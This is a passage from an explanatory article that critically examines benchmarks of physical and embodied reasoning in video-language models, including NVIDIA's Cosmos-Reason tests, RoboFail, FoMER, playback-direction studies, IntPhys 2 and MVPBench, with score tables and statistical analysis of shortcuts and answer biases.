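|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | +20.8 | +14.7 | +28.0 |
| Driving | +19.6 | +11.4 | +24.8 |
| HoloAssist | +13.0 | −3.0 | −7.2 |
| AgiBot | +9.0 | +4.8 | +10.6 |
| RoboVQA | +1.3 | +3.0 | +2.8 |
| RoboFail | +2.4 | +2.0 | +2.2 |

BridgeData V2 and the driving clips account for most of the improvement, and for 86% of it in the 56B model. NVIDIA had training questions from both of these sources and from HoloAssist, AgiBot and RoboVQA, but none from RoboFail.

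That makes RoboFail the closest thing to an independent check in the test. Over both stages of training, the 7B model gained an average of 19 points on the five sources with matching training data and 4 points on RoboFail. It finished at 62.0%, below the 67.0% of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no training from NVIDIA. The 5-point gap is well within the margin of error, and 100 questions are too few to rule out a real gain of 10 points. But the trained model also scored only 4 points higher than a program that always answers "yes" would, since "yes" is the correct answer to 58% of the RoboFail questions, according to Wang and colleagues.

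NVIDIA's researchers attribute the flat RoboFail score to the difficulty of the questions and a lack of representative training data. Both explanations are probably true. The second implies that the gains depended on training on similar material. This matters because a robot will encounter kitchens and failures that its training didn't cover.

Results for NVIDIA's later models support the same interpretation. The table below shows the scores NVIDIA reports on the 610 embodied questions for Cosmos-Reason2 and the model it is based on, Qwen3-VL. The last two columns show scores on ERQA, a separate set of questions about what robots see.

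| Size | Embodied: Qwen3-VL | Embodied: Cosmos-Reason2 | ERQA: Qwen3-VL | ERQA: Cosmos-Reason2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 48.9 | 58.0 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| 8B | 56.9 | 69.3 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 75.3 | 46.5 | 45.3 |

The largest model answered 97 more of the embodied questions correctly than its starting model, a gain far too large to be due to chance. None of the three models improved on ERQA. ERQA also covers other skills, so this doesn't prove that the models learned nothing general from the training, but better embodied reasoning should have raised their ERQA scores at least a little.

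EgoPlan-Bench is a closer comparison, since its questions are also about the next action in first-person video. In Wang and colleagues' results, Cosmos-Reason2-32B scored 7 points higher than the general model Qwen3.5-27B on NVIDIA's public questions but 12 points lower on EgoPlan-Bench. The two benchmarks nominally test the same ability, but they differ in their recordings and the style of their answer options.

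Wang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B on a quarter of their own data, leaving the first-person videos out for one copy. The copy trained with those videos scored 14 points higher on EgoPlan-Bench, where the questions come from first-person video, and within 1.6 points of the other copy on each of the remaining five tests. It also trained for more steps because it had more data, but extra training alone is unlikely to have improved one test so much more than the others. Training on recordings does improve models, but much of the improvement is limited to recordings similar to those they trained on.

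### Newer models on the same questions

By late 2026, general models had matched or passed NVIDIA's 2025 models on most of the public questions. ACE-Brain-0.7, in the last column, is Wang and colleagues' own model with 9 billion parameters. Its training data includes recordings from AgiBot, BridgeData V2 and HoloAssist.

| Source | Cosmos-Reason1-7B after RL | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | ACE-Brain-0.7 |
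|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 65.3 |
| RoboVQA | 86.8 | 87.7 | 83.6 | 100.0 |
| AgiBot | 54.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 94.3 |
| HoloAssist | 60.0 | 84.0 | 69.5 | 88.0 |
| RoboFail | 62.0 | 78.5 | 86.5 | 68.0 |

The first column comes from NVIDIA and the rest from Wang and colleagues, so small differences between the two sources mean little. Even so, it is surprising that a 7-billion-parameter model from early 2025 does as well as Claude Opus 5.5 on BridgeData V2, and the result is hard to explain without the matching training data.

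The order reverses on RoboFail, where the specially trained ACE-Brain-0.7 is 18.5 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, although its training included recordings of failures from other datasets. It answered "yes" to 84% of the RoboFail questions. When the right answer was "no", it was correct only 31% of the time, compared with 69% for GPT-6 Astra and 79% for Claude Opus 5.5. For example, ACE-Brain-0.7 classified the case of the coffee robot with the wrong cup as a success.

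A bias towards "yes" is a natural result of learning from demonstrations, because people mostly record and share attempts that worked. This bias is a serious fault in a model that supervises a robot, because if the model approves a failed step, the robot moves on to the next one and may pour coffee where there is no cup. The overall score on the 510 public questions does not show this bias. ACE-Brain-0.7 leads with 83.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 77.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 76.5%.

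Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports higher scores for some older models: 79.4% for GPT-5 and 73.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 72.2% for Google's own robotics model. A language model graded those answers, and the selection of questions may differ, so GPT-5's score doesn't show that it is better than GPT-6 Astra. NVIDIA still uses the questions, including them among 17 robotics tests in *Cosmos 3* (2026).

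#### The same questions without the video

Wang and colleagues ran a blind test on the public questions. If the questions from BridgeData V2, AgiBot and HoloAssist all had four real options and the other 210 were all yes/no, random guessing would get

(210 × ½ + 300 × ¼) / 510 = 180 / 510 = 35.3%

Questions with fewer real options, like the one about the onion, slightly raise the score expected from guessing. Without the video, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 62.0% to 37.9%, about what guessing would produce. A version trained only on the questions about tasks lost 41 points when the video was removed. The training had therefore taught the model to read the images, at least in recordings like those it trained on, rather than to recognize which answers sound right.

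### When the model rejects every option

The driving question about the residential street did not include simply keeping going among its four options, and NVIDIA's 7B model rejected all four after reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's researchers present this as a sign of better reasoning, and in a real car it would be. Under the test's rules, though, it is a bad strategy, because a refusal scores nothing while a blind guess among four options scores a quarter of a point on average. The refusal is more remarkable because reinforcement learning gave the model no credit for refusing either.

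One example can't show how often the model does this or whether it also rejects good options. A test could measure both by adding "none of these" to every question and making it the right answer to some of them. That would reward a model for detecting when none of the choices is right, which matters more on a road than in an exam because a driver doesn't get a list of options guaranteed to include the right one.

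### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

NVIDIA's test scores only the final answer, so Dissanayake and colleagues built FoMER, a test that also grades the explanation. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen model both correctly choose "withdraw bolt" as the action but give quite different reasons.

FoMER has 1,112 items, which include NVIDIA's public questions, items from two other question sets and new open-ended questions about three robot datasets. They cover ten types of task, including risk assessment and moving politely around people. Each item has a reference chain of reasoning drafted by a Qwen model. People checked these chains, added or removed steps and discarded about 12% of the questions.

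A model taking the test must explain its answer step by step. GPT-4o then scores the explanation from 1 to 10 on each of ten criteria, including agreement with the reference steps, spatial reasoning, physical cause and effect, safety, missing steps and invented details. The reasoning score is the average of these ten scores. GPT-4o marks the final answer separately, and a wrong answer doesn't lower the reasoning score.

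This table shows the reasoning score followed by the answer score, both in per cent.

| Source | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cosmos-Reason1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboVQA | 79.8 / 70.3 | 82.7 / 83.2 | 79.1 / 85.2 |
| AgiBot | 74.2 / 53.0 | 75.0 / 52.0 | 61.1 / 45.0 |
| HoloAssist | 80.0 / 44.0 | 79.9 / 70.0 | 63.6 / 46.0 |
| BridgeData V2 | 71.5 / 33.0 | 70.3 / 29.0 | 52.5 / 27.0 |
| RoboFail | 77.3 / 61.0 | 73.9 / 73.0 | 67.2 / 57.0 |
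| All 1,112 items | 76.3 / 58.1 | 72.3 / 60.6 | 62.9 / 54.5 |

Over the whole test, NVIDIA's model came within about 4 points of OpenAI's o4-mini on answers but trailed it by 13 on reasoning. This fits the evidence on training, though Dissanayake and colleagues find it surprising. NVIDIA rewarded its model for choosing correct options, and the model got better at that without learning to explain its choices equally well.

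The BridgeData V2 results cast doubt on the reasoning scores, though. O4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 70% for reasoning on these questions, but their answers were only slightly better than guesses. Dissanayake and colleagues say that separate scores help to identify models that understand a problem but fail in execution. In a multiple-choice test, however, execution only means picking a letter, and reasoning that leads to the wrong letter two times out of three probably contains a mistake about what the video shows. The judge may be giving credit for explanations that are fluent and sensible but wrong.

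The grader can easily miss such mistakes because it compares the explanation only with the question and the reference text. When Dissanayake and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-32B, which can't process images, the reasoning scores of the three models in the table changed by about one point or less. They take this as a sign of reliability, but it also shows that the grading hardly depends on looking at the scene. A model can lose marks for valid reasoning that isn't in the reference. Other Qwen models may also have an advantage, since a Qwen model drafted the references.

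Three volunteers checked the judge, GPT-4o, on 50 questions. They scored Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers at 65.0%, compared with 60.0% from GPT-4o. They scored one another's answers at 84.5%, compared with 80.9% from GPT-4o. GPT-4o was a little stricter than the volunteers but also scored them higher than Gemini. This check supports GPT-4o's scores for answers more than its scores on the ten reasoning criteria.

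FoMER also shows that answer scores can differ widely between evaluations. NVIDIA reports 58.8% on BridgeData V2 for its 7B model before reinforcement learning and 73.5% after it, while Dissanayake and colleagues measured 27.0%. All nine models in their study scored between 27% and 36.5% on that source, so the low score is more likely due to how they presented the clips or questions than to any one model. They used eight frames per clip for everything except RoboFail. In a separate trial on all the video items, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.0% with eight frames, 69.6% with the whole video and 51.9% with only the middle frame. The number of frames affects scores, but the 6.6-point difference between eight frames and the whole video can't account for a drop of more than 30 points.

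## Questions generated from the video itself

NVIDIA's third set of questions needs no annotators, because each answer follows from how software edited or simulated the clip. For example, if a program reverses a clip, the right answer is "backward". *Cosmos-Reason1* has three such tests of 100 questions each: whether a clip plays backward, where a piece of a shuffled picture belongs, and whether an object vanished while it was out of sight.

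Such questions are also cheap enough to train on. They made up 24,079 of the 30,304 questions in NVIDIA's reinforcement learning stage.

### How the tests are built

For the playback test, NVIDIA's researchers chose short clips with a lot of movement and reversed some of them. As in IntPhys, a model can't work out the answer from any single frame. The choice of clips matters because some movements, such as a child swinging, look much the same in reverse, while others, such as smoke rising from a chimney, look wrong.

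The picture puzzle combines the first frame of a real video with seven unrelated pictures that serve as distractors. The 32 pieces cut from these pictures are shuffled and shown as a video, and the model must identify which piece belongs to the left or right of the first one shown, or above or below it.

Nothing moves in this "video", so the puzzle tests how well a model matches still images. Colour and texture help a great deal. Only three other pieces come from the same picture as the first, so a model that just recognises which pieces look alike can usually rule out at least one of the four options.

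The vanishing-object test uses Libero, a robot simulator. NVIDIA's researchers vary the objects on the table and their positions, then replay a recorded movement of the robot arm while the camera circles and returns almost to its starting point. In some clips, they delete an object while it is completely hidden.

Because the camera returns to its starting view, a model could take a shortcut by comparing the first and last frames and noticing that a bowl is missing, without following the bowl in between. This wouldn't always work, since the arm may have moved the bowl, but it would work often enough to raise the model's score.

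### The 2025 results

| Model | Playback direction | Picture puzzle | Vanishing object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.0 | 31.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| o1 | 51.0 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2 | 27.2 | 48.8 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B, fine-tuned | 56.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B after reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 94.0 | 86.0 |

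On 100 questions, guessing usually scores 40% to 60% with two options and about 17% to 33% with four. The general models therefore did no better than chance on playback direction and vanishing objects. Gemini was also at chance on the puzzle, with 31%, but GPT-4o and o1 could clearly do it.

After fine-tuning, NVIDIA's model scored far above chance on the puzzle and the vanishing objects, but its 56% on playback direction could still be luck. Its 64.5% on playback direction after reinforcement learning is too high to be luck, but the 8.5-point gain has a margin of error of about 13 points, assuming the runs are independent. The 4-point gain on vanishing objects is also too small to be meaningful on its own.

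NVIDIA's researchers conclude that current models reason better about spatial relationships than about change over time. The scores are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o was good with still pictures and poor with video.

### The powder that rises from the bowl

In the clip of the pink powder, the fine-tuned model described quite accurately what a reversed video would look like, with the powder leaving the bowl and going into the container. It then dismissed reversal because it "doesn't make sense" and answered "forward", even though this strange motion was the evidence that the video was reversed.

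After reinforcement learning, the model's response described the powder increasing in the container and decreasing in the bowl, and gave the answer "backward". The response also mentioned that the on-screen text stayed the same, but this did not affect the answer.

NVIDIA's researchers describe this as recognising powder that defies gravity, but the model's answer mentions neither gravity nor upward movement. It compares two amounts at different moments, which is enough to get the question right. The example is good evidence that the model had begun to use the frames, but weak evidence that it understood why powder falls.

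When Cosmos-Reason1 explains why it thinks a clip runs forward or backward, the explanation may not show how it reached its answer. To produce the sample explanations it was fine-tuned on, NVIDIA's researchers told another model whether each clip ran forward or backward and asked it to justify that answer.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the answer alone. The model wrote nine responses to each question, and a simple rule gave a response 1 point for the right option and 0 for a wrong one. (A second reward, for the format, is left out here.) This is a verifiable reward, like those that developers use in mathematics. The training signal for each response is

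(its reward − the average reward of the nine) / their standard deviation

If three of the nine responses are right, the average is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Each right response gets +1.41 and becomes more likely, and each wrong one gets −0.71 and becomes less likely. A response that reasons correctly about the physics gets the same reward as one that reaches the same letter through a habit that happens to work.

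### A grasp of irreversibility, or skill at spotting reversal?

A model that has learned that some events can't run backward should recognise this in unfamiliar clips too. Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, using clips from a psychology experiment by Hanyu, Watanabe and Kitazawa. In that experiment, ten people watched 360 three-second clips of everyday scenes, once forward and once reversed. They mistook 39% of the reversed clips for forward ones, but only 9% of the forward clips for reversed ones.

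Matta and colleagues removed clips of back-and-forth movements, such as swinging, and kept 212 clips on which people largely agreed. These show falls, explosions, people walking, and hands cutting things up or putting them together. Each clip appears in both directions, which gives 424 items. The overall scores below are theirs. The other two columns are calculated from those scores and the F1 scores they report. An F1 score combines the share of clips of one kind that a model catches with how often it is right when it names that kind.

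| | Forward clips right | Reversed clips right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 81 | 89.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67 | 54 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77 | 42 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5 | 96 | 16 | 56.1 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 22 | 83 | 52.1 |

Overall accuracy does not show whether a model favors one answer. Cosmos-Reason1-7B identified slightly more reversed clips than people did, but only because it answered "backward" about 80% of the time. It had been trained on tens of thousands of clips to tell forward from backward playback, yet its accuracy on new material was no better than chance. GPT-5 called nearly every clip "forward".

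The human score is somewhat inflated because Matta and colleagues selected clips that the same viewers had found clear, but that can't account for a gap of 29 points. Missing frames don't explain the gap either, since GPT-4.1 scored 57.3% with 2 frames per second and 60.6% with all 30. More reasoning didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 61.1%, with the least reasoning effort, and GPT-5 missed more reversed clips when it reasoned for longer.

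#### Training that beats people

Matta and colleagues also trained two Qwen models on up to 5,000 examples from the same video collection, and both stayed at about 50% accuracy. To find out why, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, trained a small classifier to predict the playback direction directly from a vision encoder's output. The classifier did no better than chance with the Qwen models' encoders, which mostly process frames one at a time, but reached 88.8% with the video-prediction model V-JEPA as the encoder.

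InternVideo2, another video encoder, supported 81.1% accuracy on its own, but a complete model from the same family scored 50.0%. Han and colleagues traced much of the drop in accuracy to the projector, the component that converts the encoder's output into tokens for the language model. One common design mixes all the frames into a fixed number of tokens and loses their order. When Han and colleagues replaced it with one that keeps each moment separate, and trained on reversed clips from a different collection, accuracy rose to as high as 95.1%.

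The final model reached 98.1%, well above people's 89.2%. Yet adding the reversed clips to its training improved results on broader tests of temporal understanding by at most 6.0 points on VITATECS-Direction and 1.3 on TVBench. A general understanding of how events unfold would probably have produced larger gains. Since the model outscored people, it may also be using cues that they don't notice, such as the way cameras usually move. Still, the modest gains are evidence that the training taught the model something beyond the task itself.

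*Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) gives another reason to separate the two abilities. Its training method rewards a model for a correct answer that differs from its answer to the reversed clip. The training data mix playback questions with captions and open questions. This table shows the gains in percentage points. Vinoground tests whether a model can match two similar clips with two captions that differ in the order of events.

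| Model | Playback, ReverseFilm clips | Playback, UCF101 clips | Vinoground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +19.1 | +21.0 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.4 | +3.2 | +10.8 |

The model that barely improved at spotting reversal gained almost twice as much on Vinoground, so improving at one evidently doesn't require improving at the other. The first row also shows that a Qwen model can learn the playback task to some extent, which means the failures in the other two studies depended partly on the training method.

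The improvement from 50% to 64.5% mostly shows that NVIDIA's model got better at spotting reversal in clips like those it trained on. Its puzzle and vanishing-object scores may reflect equally narrow skills, because NVIDIA drew the training and test questions for each task from the same generator. A fair check would use other pictures, another simulator and a camera that doesn't return to its starting point.

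### Newer models

Open models still struggled with playback direction in October 2026. *Before It Fades* (Shin, Ro and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 50.0% and 51.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B on the two sets of playback clips that Xue and colleagues used. Most open models got exactly these scores in 2025 because they gave the same answer to every clip. The 2026 studies of this task don't cover GPT-6 Astra or the other leading closed models, which may do much better.

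A model that scores 50% on playback direction can still encode some information about order. Shin and colleagues ran each video forward and reversed and compared the model's internal activity layer by layer. The difference was largest in the middle to late layers and then faded before the model produced its answer. When they added the difference back in the later layers, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 58.1% to 65.2% on a set of questions that depend on order, but its playback scores didn't change. The model can therefore use information about order to answer questions about what happened, but not to identify which way the clip is running.

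Models can also get the order of events from position codes, the numbers that accompany the frames and mark their place in the sequence. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, reversed the frames but left the codes in their original order. Qwen3-VL described the reversed event that the frames showed. Molmo2, an open model with a similar score on ordinary questions, described the original event, although it had seen only the reversed frames. When the clip was reversed in the ordinary way, so that frames and codes agreed, Molmo2 usually got the direction right. Two models with similar scores can therefore fail on quite different videos.

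Asking about playback also gives the model a hint that something may be wrong. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) showed models a reversed clip in which a candle grows back, and one model described the candle as melting. In a related test with shuffled frames, mixed scenes and missing seconds, people detected 97% of the temporal disruptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.6% and Qwen3-VL-235B 3.1%. Gemini detected 91.3% of visual oddities such as inserted objects.

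*Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the help that written answers give by using video frames as the answer options. A model watches a video and must pick the frames that come just before or after a named action. One wrong option shows the correct frames in reverse order. The ten models tested included the 2026 systems Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5V-Turbo, and more than half of the ten scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

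Most video tests would not reveal this weakness. When *Video-Index* (2026) shuffled the frames in 51 of these tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-8B kept 96% of their accuracy in the median test.

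## Possible and impossible events: IntPhys 2 and matched video pairs

In June 2025, Meta released two benchmarks that use closely matched videos with different correct answers, which makes it harder for a model to score well without following the events. IntPhys 2 tests whether a model can tell if events in computer-generated scenes are physically possible. The Minimal Video Pairs benchmark, or MVPBench, has about 55,000 questions on videos from older datasets.

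### One scene, four videos

IntPhys 2 borrows the violation-of-expectation method from infant research, which compares a viewer's reactions to possible and impossible events. Meta's researchers rendered the scenes in Unreal Engine, a game engine, with realistic light and shadow. In one scene from *IntPhys 2*, a silver ball rolls down a path:

| Video | At the start | At the meeting point | Afterwards | Correct answer |
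|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A brick stands in the ball's path | The ball reaches the brick | The ball changes course | Possible |
| 2 | A brick stands in the ball's path | The ball reaches the brick | The ball carries on as before | Impossible |
| 3 | The path is clear | The ball reaches the same spot | The ball carries on as before | Possible |
| 4 | The path is clear | The ball reaches the same spot | The ball changes course | Impossible |

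The brick appears in one possible and one impossible video, and so does the change of course. A model that uses only one of these features gets half the answers right. To get all four right, it has to combine whether the brick was in the path with whether the ball changed course.

Each scene tests one of four principles, and each principle forbids something:

- Permanence: an object can't appear or cease to exist while it is out of sight.
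- Immutability: an object can't change its shape or texture.
- Continuity: an object can't get from one place to another without passing through the space between.
- Solidity: an object can't pass through another object.

The labels are approximate. The ball in video 2 violates solidity, but in video 4 no object passes through another. The ball turns for no reason, which violates inertia. Immutability is also less clearly a matter of physics than the others. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a paper on a video-prediction model, treats a sudden change of colour as a visual disturbance and only teleportation as a physical one.

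The scenes in IntPhys 2 rely on something going out of view, as in NVIDIA's vanishing-object test. A cup rotates, a hot-air balloon rises past the object, or the camera moves behind a barrier and comes back. Meta's researchers attribute some of people's errors on the first IntPhys to the artificial look of its screens.

### Size, human baseline and results

The test has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each. The main set contains 1,012 videos in 253 scenes, and half of those videos show possible events. Its easy scenes show bright spheres and cubes on a tiled floor, while the hard ones show objects such as suitcases and air-conditioning units against busy backgrounds. Another 344 videos form a held-out set whose answers Meta keeps private, and the remaining 60 are for calibration.

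Three people rated each video for plausibility on a four-point scale, and their majority verdict was correct for 96.4% of the main set and 92.4% of the held-out set. Each person saw all four videos of a scene, in random order among up to 96 videos, and could notice that a ball had behaved differently in an earlier one. The language models lacked this advantage because they judged each video without having seen the others.

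The models also had an advantage, because Meta's researchers ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and kept the best score on the main set.

| | Method of answering | Main set | Held-out set | First IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Words | 53.8 | 53.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Words | 52.3 | 49.1 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Words | 52.3 | 52.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Words | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
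| VideoMAEv2 | Prediction error | 53.8 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | Prediction error | 49.4 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| V-JEPA | Prediction error | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Prediction error | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| People | Ratings | 96.4 | 92.4 | – |

Guessing would score 50% on average. With 1,012 videos, the standard error of guessing is 1.6 points, so the best of twelve independent runs of guessing would average 52.6%. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than that, and GPT-4o did only slightly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash's small advantage over guessing is probably real, since it also scored 56.1% on the held-out set, where each model had only one run.

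All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would perform. It does show how much changing the scenes can affect a model's score. V-JEPA fell from almost perfect on the first IntPhys to nearly chance on a test of much the same principles.

### Prediction error and answers in words

V-JEPA can't answer questions, because it has no language component. Meta trained it to predict missing parts of videos, in the form of the numerical codes that its encoder produces rather than as pixels. Researchers therefore measure how wrong its predictions are, and call the error its surprise. The procedure is:

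1. Cut the video into short overlapping windows.
2. Give the model the first frames of a window and have it predict the codes for the rest.
3. Measure the distance between the predicted codes and the codes of the frames that actually followed.
4. Average this distance over all the windows.

The score for a matched pair is then

*S* = average error on the impossible video − average error on the possible video

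and the model gets the pair right if *S* is above zero. With errors of 0.45 and 0.42, for example, *S* is 0.03 and the pair counts as correct. The size of the gap makes no difference. Busy scenes are harder to predict than quiet ones, but both videos in a pair show the same scene, so this largely cancels out.

A language model is given one video, without its partner, and has to judge whether the objects behave as they would on Earth. The prompt includes instructions to ignore the quality of the simulation and to reply with yes or no, or with 1 or 0. These instructions add ways to fail that are unrelated to physics. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with yes or no than with digits, and Qwen2.5-VL couldn't follow the instruction to answer with a digit at all.

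The two kinds of score are not directly comparable, although they share a column in the table. The prediction models' percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 506 pairs, while the language models' percentages match whole numbers out of 1,012 single videos. Choosing the odder of two videos is easier than judging one alone, because it doesn't require a fixed standard for what counts as odd.

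Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, gives a rough conversion. Suppose that a model assigns each video a plausibility value with some random noise, and that the averages for possible and impossible videos lie *d* units of noise apart. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the expected scores are

pairs: Φ(*d* / √2)  single videos, with the best threshold: Φ(*d* / 2)

V-JEPA 2's 57.5% on pairs gives *d* ≈ 0.27, which corresponds to 55.3% on single videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.6%, so V-JEPA 2's apparent lead disappears. If anything, the conversion overestimates V-JEPA 2's accuracy on single videos, because it doesn't account for how much easier it is to compare two videos of the same scene.

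Later papers still use several scoring methods. *PhiZero* (2026) compares the likelihoods that its model assigns to the two videos in a pair. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) takes yes/no answers on single videos and reports the gap between accuracy on possible and impossible ones. This gap helps reveal a bias toward one answer, since a model that calls every video possible gets 50% overall but has a gap of 100 points. *PhysMRV* (2026) averages the two accuracies to reduce the effect of such a bias, but on the main set, where half of the videos are possible, that average equals ordinary accuracy. A fairer comparison would test every kind of model on the same pairs, as *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) does with IntPhys-X, its test of sight and sound.

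#### Does a larger error mean that the model expected the right thing?

An object that teleports breaks a law of physics, but a model could make a large error on the clip just because such movement is rare in ordinary video. To separate the effect of impossible physics from that of rare motion, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, flipped and reversed clips from two older tests. Mirroring a clip leaves its physics intact. Turning it upside down or playing it backward makes it implausible if gravity or momentum matters, but keeps the basic statistics of the motion the same.

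On clips from GRASP, a test with simulated objects, V-JEPA's error rose when the clips were upside-down or reversed but not when they were mirrored, as it should for a model that has learned how the physical world behaves. On clips from the first IntPhys, its error rose only for the mirrored ones. This is evidence against the idea that its 98.3% score on that test came from knowledge of physics.

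The error can also come from the wrong part of the picture. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) marked when and where each violation becomes visible and compared the error there with the error over the whole prediction. It tested an early version of a V-JEPA model trained on recordings from young children's head-mounted cameras. Over the whole prediction, the model got 66 of 150 pairs right, but in 19 of those 66 the error at the violation itself was higher for the possible video. Since 66 out of 150 is below chance, much of this disagreement could be noise. A similar model provides a stronger example. It scored about 80% on continuity by the usual method, but only 54% when just the error at the violation was counted.

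### MVPBench and the rule that both answers must be right

MVPBench asks the language model a question about each video and scores the answers in pairs. *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) draws on nine existing sources, including videos from the first IntPhys, CLEVRER's collisions, recordings of a robot handling objects, and clips of everyday human activities. According to Meta's *Leaderboard*, which tracks results on both tests, the benchmark automatically pairs videos that differ only slightly and have opposite answers to the same question.

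For example, a pair might be two clips of a robot arm and a red block, with the question "Does the arm push the block to the left or to the right?" The answer is left in one clip and right in the other. The table, the arm, the block and the wording don't help tell the clips apart.

The model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly. For a model that guesses at random between two options, the chance of that is

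½ × ½ = ¼

so the chance level falls from 50% to 25%. A biased model does even worse. Take 100 pairs, or 200 questions, about whether an event is possible, and a model that always answers "yes". It is right about the possible video in every pair and wrong about the impossible one. That makes 100 correct answers out of 200, or 50%, but not one correct pair. Under ordinary marking, this model looks exactly like one that guesses. Under pair marking, one gets 0% and the other about 25%.

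The same arithmetic shows what a middling score can hide:

| Hypothetical model | Single questions right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every answer | 50% | 25% |
| Always answers "yes" | 50% | 0% |
| Understands 20% of pairs and guesses the rest | 60% | 40% |
| Understands 40% of pairs and answers "yes" to the rest | 70% | 40% |

In 2025, the best open model got 40.2% of MVPBench pairs right, which is a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. People got 92.9%. As the last two rows show, the model may have understood about a fifth of the pairs if it guessed when it didn't know, or about two fifths if it followed a fixed habit. Reporting the score on single questions alongside the score on pairs would help distinguish these cases.

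IntPhys 2 has matched sets of videos and could use this rule too, but its published accuracy for language models counts each video separately. A model that always answers "possible" therefore gets 50%, even though scoring by set would show that it doesn't distinguish possible events from impossible ones.

Only 22% of the benchmark's questions belong to its intuitive physics part, although its name refers to physical understanding. Nearly half are about a robot handling objects, and these usually test whether a model can see what happened rather than judge whether it was possible. Another weakness is that the benchmark relies on older public datasets, whose videos a model may have seen in training. Cosmos-Reason2, for example, may have seen those from IntPhys and CLEVRER. Matched pairs don't prevent this, though they do stop a model from gaining points through a habit such as answering "yes".

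### Missed frames, unfamiliar graphics or missing physics?

A model can fail these tests even if it knows the relevant physics. The sampled frames may leave out the decisive moment, or the model may not recognise the objects in a rendered scene. Meta's researchers checked the first possibility on IntPhys 2 by giving language models between 10 and 120 frames per video. Most of the models did worse with more frames, which suggests that missing frames were not the main problem.

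For the prediction models, limited memory is a more plausible explanation. V-JEPA did best with windows of 16 frames at 6 frames per second, less than three seconds of video. Objects in IntPhys 2 often stay hidden for longer than that. By the time an object should reappear, the window no longer contains any sign of it, so the model has no basis for predicting its return. V-JEPA 2 did best with eight-second windows and had the highest score of the four, which fits this explanation, though the two models also differ in other ways.

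Longer windows alone are not enough. In a calibration scene, *IntPhys 2* plots V-JEPA's error over time with a window long enough to include the ball before it disappeared. The error rose when the ball rolled into view and sped up. But when the ball should have come back, almost 200 frames later, the error was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones.

NVIDIA's video generator, Cosmos-Predict1, has a different problem. When Meta's researchers decoded its compressed version of the input frames, the ball was missing from some of them, although it was plainly visible in the original video. The model had lost this small object during compression, before any physical prediction.

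The graphics alone probably don't explain the low scores. V-JEPA did very well on the first IntPhys, which looks much less like real video than IntPhys 2 does, and people needed only ten sample clips to get used to the newer scenes. The evidence is weaker for language models, because the two Gemini models also scored about 56% on the first IntPhys, and V-JEPA's results can't show whether Gemini would do better with real footage.

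#### What the encoders pick up

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating these explanations. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the output of video encoders to sort the possible events in both tests from the impossible ones, as Han and colleagues did for playback direction. Every video had 16 frames. If those frames hadn't shown the event, or the encoder couldn't interpret the graphics, the probe would have had nothing to learn from.

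On IntPhys 2, a scene counted as correct only if the probe scored both possible videos above both impossible ones. Any two of the four videos could rank highest, which gives six combinations, and only one is correct, so chance is 16.7%. This table gives the results for the strongest type of probe.

| Encoder | IntPhys 2, scenes right | MVPBench, pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE | 73.9 | 91.9 |
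| V-JEPA 2 | 66.0 | 94.4 |
| V-JEPA | 64.7 | 95.0 |
| LTX-Video, a video generator | 48.4 | 83.0 |
| Chance | 16.7 | 25.0 |

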